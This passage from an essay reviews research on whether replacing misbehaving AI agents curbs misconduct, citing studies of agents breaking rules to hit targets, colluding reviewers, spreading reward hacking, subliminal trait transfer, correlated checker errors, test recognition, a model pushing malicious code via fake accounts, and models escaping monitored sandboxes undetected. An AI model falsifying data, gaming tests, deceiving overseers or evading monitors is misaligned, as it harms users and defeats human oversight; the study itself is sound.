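The remaining offender's own high acceptance rate explains much of this apparent contagion. When both GPT-6-Luna agents were new, each accepted in 31 percent of its verdicts, so both would accept in about 10 percent of episodes if their verdicts were independent. A remaining offender accepted in 75 percent of its verdicts. Pairing it with a newcomer that still accepted 31 percent of the time would raise the joint rate to about 23 percent. The newcomers actually accepted 40 percent of the time, which would make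 the joint rate 30 percent, close to the 33 percent that Cahyono observed. The rise from 31 to 40 percent may be due to chance. The Gemini results give clearer evidence of influence, because newcomers accepted 49 percent of the time beside an offender and 22 percent beside another newcomer.

Replacing one offender with a different model did not reliably prevent a relapse. With the reward on, Cahyono tested all six pairings of a remaining offender with a newcomer running a different model, and joint rule-breaking returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were new, the same mixtures of models began breaking rules jointly within five episodes in 38 of 90 runs. The newcomer's model made a large difference. Beside a GPT-6-Luna offender, rule-breaking returned in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer but only 6 of 15 with a Gemini newcomer. Cahyono did not test different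 models with the reward off.

### Where the agents keep the habit

When the reward stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended joint rule-breaking in every history, although the models had not changed. Cahyono then erased only parts of the memory to find out where the habit was stored. The table again shows the share of episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Removed from both agents' memories | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
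|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No single part caused the misconduct to persist in all three models. Deleting the messages would have stopped it in GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek.

A small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that the habit depends on remembering the reward. When the agents could recall only their last five episodes, both accepted in 24 percent of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five, when they could no longer recall any rewarded episodes. When the agents had full memories, both accepted in 72 percent of episodes in each period. Unrewarded episodes alone did not sustain GPT-6-Luna's rule-breaking, whereas the exaggerated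 judgments in the human laboratory groups outlasted their founders by several generations.

Making the rule possible to follow worked best. Cahyono removed the limit on message length, told the agents that they could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Former offenders accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, almost the same as agents with no memory. This shows that the former offenders used the logs once they had them. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if a partner could send a log but didn't.

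These results come from one game with an unusual rule that nobody can obey while still approving good work. Cahyono considers it reasonable to start accepting summaries under such a rule and sees only the habit's persistence as a problem. The study also continues only histories in which the rule-breaking formed within ten rewarded episodes, so it may overstate how firmly the habit holds in pairs that adopt it more slowly. In a pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, the habit continued when the reward ended without notice, but when the agents were told that the reward had stopped, there was only 1 joint acceptance in 25 episodes.

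Cahyono's newcomers also start with no memory, while a company that upgrades its model may keep the old records. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested the effect of such records by changing the model partway through linked series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. The new model tended to adopt the old one's ways of reasoning and using tools. For example, a large model given a small model's shopping history mentioned the budget and checked its work about as rarely as the small model did.

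These are ordinary work habits, not misconduct, and both good and bad habits passed on. Giving the new model a summary of the history instead of the full record reduced the effect. This helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one but hurt performance when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. If a habit of breaking rules passes on in the same way, a new model could pick it up without interacting with any of the agents that started it.

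### When matching behavior is not a norm

Two agents that both accept unverified work may share a norm, or each may have concluded separately that summaries are good enough. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that observing behavior alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Under their definition, a norm requires both the behavior and expectations about what others typically do and what one ought to do. Members of a group may also behave alike because they imitate one another or benefit from cooperating.

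The experiment used 12 agents in groups of four. In each round, an agent received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and split it equally, so each token an agent gave earned 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only 0.4 to the giver. After each round, the agents privately reported what they thought was typical and what they thought was acceptable. Over 20 rounds they came to agree on both, but less strongly on what was acceptable. The contributions alone would not have revealed this difference.

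Muralidharan and colleagues also replaced four of the 12 agents with newcomers whose idea of an acceptable contribution was half the group's. The gap between the newcomers and the others almost disappeared within five rounds when the replacement came after 20 rounds, but some of it remained when the replacement came after ten. An established pattern of good conduct can therefore survive the replacement of a third of the group, although the newcomers may have just imitated the majority. The main results come from small, older models, and the act of asking about expectations raised contributions.

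The same distinction applies to Cahyono's pairs. If the agents accepted each other's work only because they expected the same in return, the remaining offender should have stopped when its new partner rejected everything. DeepSeek hardly changed, while GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted somewhat less often. Cahyono also had an auditor ask GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. A false yes would have saved the partner 10 points, but none of the agents lied. The agents' behavior seems to reflect a private belief that summaries are good enough more than loyalty to a partner.

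### Different models under the same target

Cahyono's cross-model results suggest that models differ in how readily they break a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly by giving models the same jobs and targets in 40 simulated workplace tasks. Its revised version covers 12 models. In one task, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model, Minimax-M2.7, changed the laboratory results of the other 25 so they would pass the screening.

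A panel of AI judges found intentional violations in 0 percent of runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 62.8 percent of runs by Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 models had rates of 25 percent or more. All the models had the same tasks, tools and targets, so differences in the workplace can't explain this spread. Selection can't explain it either, because the researchers assigned the models to the tasks, whereas financial advisers and their employers choose each other. The spread is therefore good evidence that models have different dispositions, which correspond to the person effect in human studies.

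A disposition in this sense is a tendency to respond to certain situations in certain ways, so a model that looks honest in one role may behave badly in a similar one. Li and colleagues compared two tasks in which an agent checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and writes a report. Across the models, agents committed violations in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal.

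Replacing a model with a newer one from the same developer does not always reduce violations. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate fell in five cases and rose in four. Only two changes were too large to be plausibly due to chance. The rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 percent for Grok and from 6.3 to 21.2 percent for GPT.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether an AI agent breaks a rule depends on both the model and its situation. The researchers gave 12 open models 97 workplace tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that lacked a required signature. In some runs the user stated the rule, and in others the agent had to find it in an internal document. In half of the runs, the researchers pressed the agent to continue until the task was complete. When the rule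 was in a document, this pressure raised the average violation rate from 32.2 to 43.6 percent. Under pressure, the rates for individual models ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. The rule had appeared on the agent's screen before almost all of these violations, so few of them happened because the agent had missed it.

The effects were far from additive. Without the added pressure, moving the rule from the user's instructions to a document raised the violation rate by 45 to 64 percentage points in six of the models and by no more than about five points in the other six. A company could fix the problem by replacing the susceptible models, or fix most of it by putting the rule in the instructions. Even under pressure to finish, gpt-oss-120b broke only 15.5 percent of the rules that the user stated.

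### The same model in different company

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents who could trade, vote, steal, fight and set fire to buildings. Four towns used a different model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Every town had the same rules and starting conditions. The table shows violations as a share of all actions by each model's agents.

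| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's rate was about ten times lower in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but only four of the ten agents there used models that had behaved well in their own towns. Grok agents may instead provoke one another. All of the agents in the Grok town were dead within four days, so its rate also covers a much shorter and more violent period. The figures for each town come from a single representative run, and the mixed town had only two or three agents of each model. The slight rise for Claude, for example, reflects three violations in 8,168 actions.

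Agents with the same model also behaved differently. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, while the third committed 3. The three had different roles and experiences. Replacing all of them would have removed a fairly harmless agent along with the two main offenders.

The count also leaves out dishonesty. The Claude town had no thefts, assaults or arson, but it had more confirmed deception than any other town. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when the records showed it had some.

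Adding agents with safety instructions does not always make a group less harmful. In simulations reported in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), raising the share of such agents reduced a measure of collective harm when the agents used English but increased it when they used Japanese.

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varied an agent's surroundings more systematically. It gave six models 210 tasks under 16 combinations of good, neutral and bad supervisors, coworkers and memories. Bad supervisors pressed the agent to act before getting approval, bad coworkers treated shortcuts as normal, and bad memories contained grudges or examples of acting first and checking later. The study counted how often the agent disclosed confidential information, did something destructive or delivered poor work.

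Changing the supervisor from good to bad raised the share of runs with at least one of these outcomes by 42.7 percentage points. The same change raised it by 39.8 points for coworkers and 33.5 points for memory. Some models were much more sensitive than others. Compared with neutral conditions, a bad supervisor raised the rate from 30.0 to 74.8 percent for GPT-5.2, but only from 12.9 to 21.4 percent for HY-3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. The bad supervisors sometimes explicitly asked for forbidden actions, so the results reflect obedience as well as the subtler influence of an organization's culture.

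The rate of unauthorized disclosure rose from 16.5 percent with no bad influences to 60.1 percent with two, but fell to 50.3 percent with all three. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third bad influence may add little pressure once two are present, and may even create confusion.

When Luo and colleagues gave agents with bad memories a supportive supervisor and careful coworkers, harmful outcomes rose by 14.5 percentage points, with increases in all six models. The experiment does not show why. Research on human misconduct at work often links it to resentment or a sense of injustice, but neither would explain why the agents behaved worse when they were treated better. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can behave like employees in many ways without doing so for the same reasons.

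## Where replacing AI models differs from replacing staff

Replacing an employee brings in a different person, but a new AI agent running on the same model has the same trained parameters as the agent it replaces, and therefore the same dispositions. In the additive model, all copies have the same person effect. Replacing one copy with another discards only the memory the old copy built up on the job.

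An operator that replaces the worst-behaved copies of a model with fresh ones could easily mistake chance for improvement. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model that breaks a rule in 20 percent of cases, and each copy handles ten cases. By chance alone, about six copies will break the rule in six or more of their ten cases. If the company replaces those six with fresh copies, the rate of violations in those positions will fall from at least 60 percent to about 20 percent, even though the new copies are just as likely to break the rule as the old ones were.

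Copies can still behave differently if they have different roles or memories, as the three Gemini agents did in the mixed town of *Emergence World*. To change the disposition they share, the operator has to switch models or the developer has to retrain the current one. Retraining can correct every copy the developer runs, which no employer can do with its staff, but a fault introduced during training also reaches every copy.

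### Rehiring and the fear of dismissal

A dismissed adviser takes any personal tendency toward misconduct to the next firm, whereas an AI model already works for many users at once. A company that drops the model protects its own clients, but the model's misconduct continues elsewhere unless other users drop it too or the developer fixes or withdraws it. This follows from how developers supply models, and no experiment has measured how much misconduct is prevented by dropping, fixing or withdrawing one.

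Models also don't choose their employers, and they don't resign when misconduct occurs around them, as some honest advisers do. A model may refuse a task, but its user can then switch to one that complies, so selection can still happen through the buyer instead of the worker. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants chose an agent to report die rolls for them and earned more money for higher reports. They could see how each agent had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

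An adviser who is dismissed loses income and reputation. An AI agent has no career to lose, so a threat to replace it can work only if its training makes it respond to such threats. The limited evidence on penalties is discouraging. In Cahyono's game, even penalties that came with an audit message worked well on only one of three models. The developer that sells the model does have a reputation, so public exposure may put more pressure on the developer than on the agent.

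### Contagion through shared work

Misconduct can spread between AI agents, and researchers can test this without the selection problem that complicates studies of employees. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) placed 1,260 agents in 420 teams and gave each agent a coding task in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass. In some teams, a scripted teammate said that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others, it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, and in the rest it said nothing.

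The cheating rate was 66.2 percent after the teammate's dishonest message, 62.9 percent when the teammate was silent, and 55.7 percent after the honest message. The honest message had the larger effect, whereas Dimmock and Gerken think that people pick up bad behavior more easily than good. But these averages combine very different models. In an earlier study of the same seven models, two never cheated and one always did. The teammate influenced only the models whose behavior was not already fixed.

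*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found much stronger contagion. The agents again faced a faulty test they could pass only by breaking a rule, but this time they could read their teammates' submitted code. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. By contrast, colleagues with bad records raised financial advisers' risk of misconduct by a little over a third. The result still depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

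The two experiments' results probably differ because Vaid's agents saw a working method and evidence that the system had approved it. Ozer and colleagues gave each teammate a different task, so an agent could adopt the idea of cheating but not copy a solution. This suggests a demonstrated technique spreads more easily among AI agents than a claim about what is normal. Both studies support a causal effect, but only in programming tasks where honest work is bound to fail.

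Catching the first offender may not stop misconduct from spreading. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents that then read the record still cheated. Dismissing a broker has the same limitation, but the operator of AI agents can also delete the example from the record. Deleting it won't help much if the instructions encourage cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 33 percent of agents cheated while the record was still empty, mainly because the instructions said the system accepts code that passes the tests.

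Ozer and colleagues forbade AI agents to discuss their tasks and told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. Prohibited discussion was twice as common in the teams told about the auditor.

### Targets and orders

Of the mechanisms that sustain misconduct in human organizations, pressure to meet targets most clearly applies to AI agents too. Agents broke rules to meet goals in several of the experiments already described, and a replacement faces the same pressure unless the operator changes the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar pattern in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI, one model was given a test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, and it ran code on an outside service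 to try to get into the institute's own systems.

Every model tried to cheat, which points to something they share, whether in the tests or in how developers train models. But AISI also found that how often models tried to cheat depended heavily on the training techniques used, and it found no clear link between frequency and capability. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

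A manager who delegates to a machine can also ask for misconduct less openly. In the first experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. The honest share fell to about 50 percent when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15 percent when they set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. People using the dial could set a goal without saying how the machine should reach it, much as a bank executive does with a sales goal.

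The same researchers compared how human and AI agents respond to dishonest instructions. They recruited 390 people to write instructions for both kinds of agent, and 975 others to act as the human agents, who earned more if they complied. The AI agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When the instructions called for full cheating on the die rolls, Llama complied 79 percent of the time and the other three models 98 percent. In a second task, where cheating meant underreporting income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60 percent of such instructions. Human agents complied with about 25 to 40 percent of dishonest instructions across the two tasks.

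The wording of the instructions does not explain this gap, because models still complied with instructions written for people, and many people still refused instructions written for models. Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions, while general reminders about fairness worked less well. A company would therefore need to anticipate each kind of misconduct and write a separate prohibition for it.

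Replacing employees with AI agents could therefore remove people who would have refused a dishonest order. However, Köbis and colleagues tested models that are now outdated, and participants in the die-roll task could gain only a few cents per roll. Current models vary too much in how readily they break rules for the 98 percent figure to apply to all of them.

Leadership also matters for AI agents, mainly through the instructions and questions they receive while working. Bad supervisors had the largest effect of the three influences in *Workerville*. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could finish only by breaking a documented rule. The agents tended to break the rule when the user was silent, agreed with everything or left the decision to them. They more often stopped and reported back when the user asked for the basis of each action.

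A new supervisor can change an AI agent's instructions immediately, whereas a new chief executive inherits colleagues whom the old one appointed. But old instructions may remain in the agent's memory, and the supervisor cannot change what the developer trained into the model. Experiments so far cover individual tasks, so they provide little evidence about how leaders shape groups of agents over months.

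### What a successor can inherit

A newcomer can learn an old practice from written records. In Vaid's study, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. The notes passed on little of the habit, perhaps because they left out much of the original exchange. Choi and colleagues, who studied ordinary work habits, also found that a summary passed on less than the full history.

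AI models can also inherit traits in a way that has no close human counterpart. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text produced by an existing model, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that the student can pick up a trait that the text never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they gave the teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained the student on those numbers. The student sometimes began to favor cats too.

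The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the starting point from which developers make more specialized versions. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its parameters slightly away from the base model's. Training a student with the same starting parameters to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to move its parameters in a similar direction. The student then acquires the trait too, because the same parameters affect both the numbers and the preference. The same training need not have this effect on a student with different starting parameters.

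*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition on small models, using preferences for particular animals. It counted a transfer when the student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
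|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can transfer between models that don't share a base model, but the effect is usually much weaker. Exceptions include an increase of 61 points between two models with different starting parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between unrelated models. Training a Qwen model on numbers from an OLMo model that favored tigers did not make Qwen favor them, and the preference did not transfer from Qwen to OLMo either.

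Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues produced it without this shortcut. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a teacher model can pass on an ability as well as a preference. A student became better at counting letters after training on its teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored about the same as its control, 9.5 percent compared with 9.3 percent.

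If the same happens with misconduct, a company that trains a successor on a misbehaving model's output could pass on the misconduct even after deleting every visible example of it. Using a different base model should greatly reduce this risk. But these experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, so they don't show how readily a model would pass on a tendency to break rules at work.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

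A new auditor may be stricter than the old one, notice different things, or both. Replacing an AI checker with a fresh copy of the same model can provide only the added strictness, since the copy has no past decisions to defend. If the old checker missed a kind of violation because of its training, the new copy will probably miss it too.

A different model may notice more, but its mistakes can overlap with the old model's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models answering harder questions with more options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

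Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who chooses a second developer may therefore get less independence than expected.

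Kim and colleagues also studied models that grade other models. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially models related to it. Shared mistakes also weaken checks for misconduct. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of violations. If their misses are independent, 4 percent of violations get past both, but if the second checker misses half of what the first misses, 10 percent do.

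The study is strong evidence that models share mistakes on exam questions, but much weaker evidence that they share faults in conduct. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated people would agree on them. An operator can test a new checker more directly by planting violations that the old one missed.

### Replaying one history

The operator of AI agents can replace all of them at once and change nothing else, which Georgia did not do with its traffic police. The operator can also erase the agents' memories, but this removes useful knowledge of the work along with any bad habits.

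Researchers can also continue one history under two conditions, as Cahyono did. Both groups then start from the same point, so the comparison does not need to assume parallel trends. Researchers still need to repeat each run, because a model can respond differently to the same history.

AISI used this method after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to press that person to approve it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues resumed the task from just before the submission, using a summary of the work so far (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Another program simulated the internet, so the new attacks could not harm anyone.

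The model had described its target as part of the exercise, so the researchers added to the summary up to 16 details indicating that the target was a real person. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. With all 16 details and an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when the researchers questioned the model directly at the same point, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

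Researchers can question an AI model and also see how the same model behaves when nobody has asked, which an employer can't do with an employee. This comparison shows that a model's answers about right and wrong can be a poor guide to its conduct, so interviewing a replacement before giving it the job would not be enough. The comparison concerns one unusual incident, but six of the seven models tested this way showed the same inconsistency to some degree.

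### Tests that a model recognizes

A model may behave well because it suspects a test. Most evidence about AI agents comes from artificial tasks, which newer models are often good at recognizing. Employees also behave better during an inspection, but the advisers on BrokerCheck had no reason to behave differently for the economists who would later study their records.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in only 0.3 percent. This drop may overstate the success of the replacement, because the newer Anthropic models considered that they might be in a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had better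 dispositions or were better at recognizing the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The problem seems to be growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models are losing some of the properties that help monitors catch them. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 percent of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering the possibility doesn't always change what a model does. Anthropic's own review of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the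 blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size of the effect, or even of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

A model's suspicion that an exercise is simulated can also lead researchers to overestimate misconduct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 percent of the simulated exercises, but in 89 percent of them it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed real people were involved.

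A replacement model can also be better at avoiding detection than the one before it. AISI told models to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. Excluding runs in which the model refused, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest environment succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The recorded rate of misconduct could therefore fall after a replacement just because the new model is harder to catch.

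Finally, a replacement may differ in ability as well as in goals. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 attacked at nearly the same rate, in 1 percent of runs, but mostly held back because the attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 with the same goals might overcome the obstacles. The later OpenAI models did attack more often, at 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers think greater ability may be part of the reason.

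### Three models under the same target

A company that replaces its AI model with a newer version from the same developer could put too much blame on the target it set if the misconduct continues. In an invented example, the original model breaks a rule in 20 percent of cases while trying to meet the target, and the newer version does so in 18 percent. An unrelated model with the same target, tools and records does so in 3 percent.

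The first comparison shows only that this particular replacement made little difference. Even with 1,000 cases for each model, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. The target may explain the similar results, but the two versions may also share a disposition because they have the same base model or similar training.

With the target in place, the unrelated model breaks the rule in 3% of cases, so the target does not drive every model to the old model's rate of about 20%. If the effects of model and target are additive, the target adds the same amount to both models' rates. That amount is at most three points, because the unrelated model's rate without the target can't be below zero. At least 17 of the old model's 20 points would then come from its disposition.

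But the target may tempt only models with a certain disposition. The table shows two possible results of removing the target, both consistent with everything the company has seen so far.

| Model | With the target | Without it, if the effects are additive | Without it, if misconduct needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 18% | 1% |
| Related replacement | 18% | 16% | 1% |
| Unrelated model | 3% | 1% | 1% |

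In the additive case, the target adds only two points to every model's rate, so the company should change the model, because removing the target would achieve little. In the other case, nearly all of the old model's misconduct requires both the model's disposition and the target. Switching to the unrelated model would remove 17 of the 20 points, and keeping the old model without the target would remove 19. The two reductions add up to more than 20, so dividing the blame between model and target makes no sense. The company can tell which case it is in by running the old model without the target.

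The company should also check whether the 3 percent understates the unrelated model's tendency to break the rule. The model may have detected the test, or it may have been inclined to break the rule but unable to. The company could make the violation easier to carry out, and compare the model's behavior in the test with a sample of its ordinary work. If the rate then rises to about 20 percent, the target again becomes the more likely explanation.

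If the unrelated model had broken the rule in 19 percent of cases from the start, that would have been stronger evidence against the target than the first replacement alone, but still not conclusive, because models from different developers can share faults. Removing the target would also settle whether a shared fault was to blame. If misconduct requires both the target and a susceptible model, and the company keeps the target because the unrelated model does not break the rule under it, the company will have to repeat the test every time it changes models.
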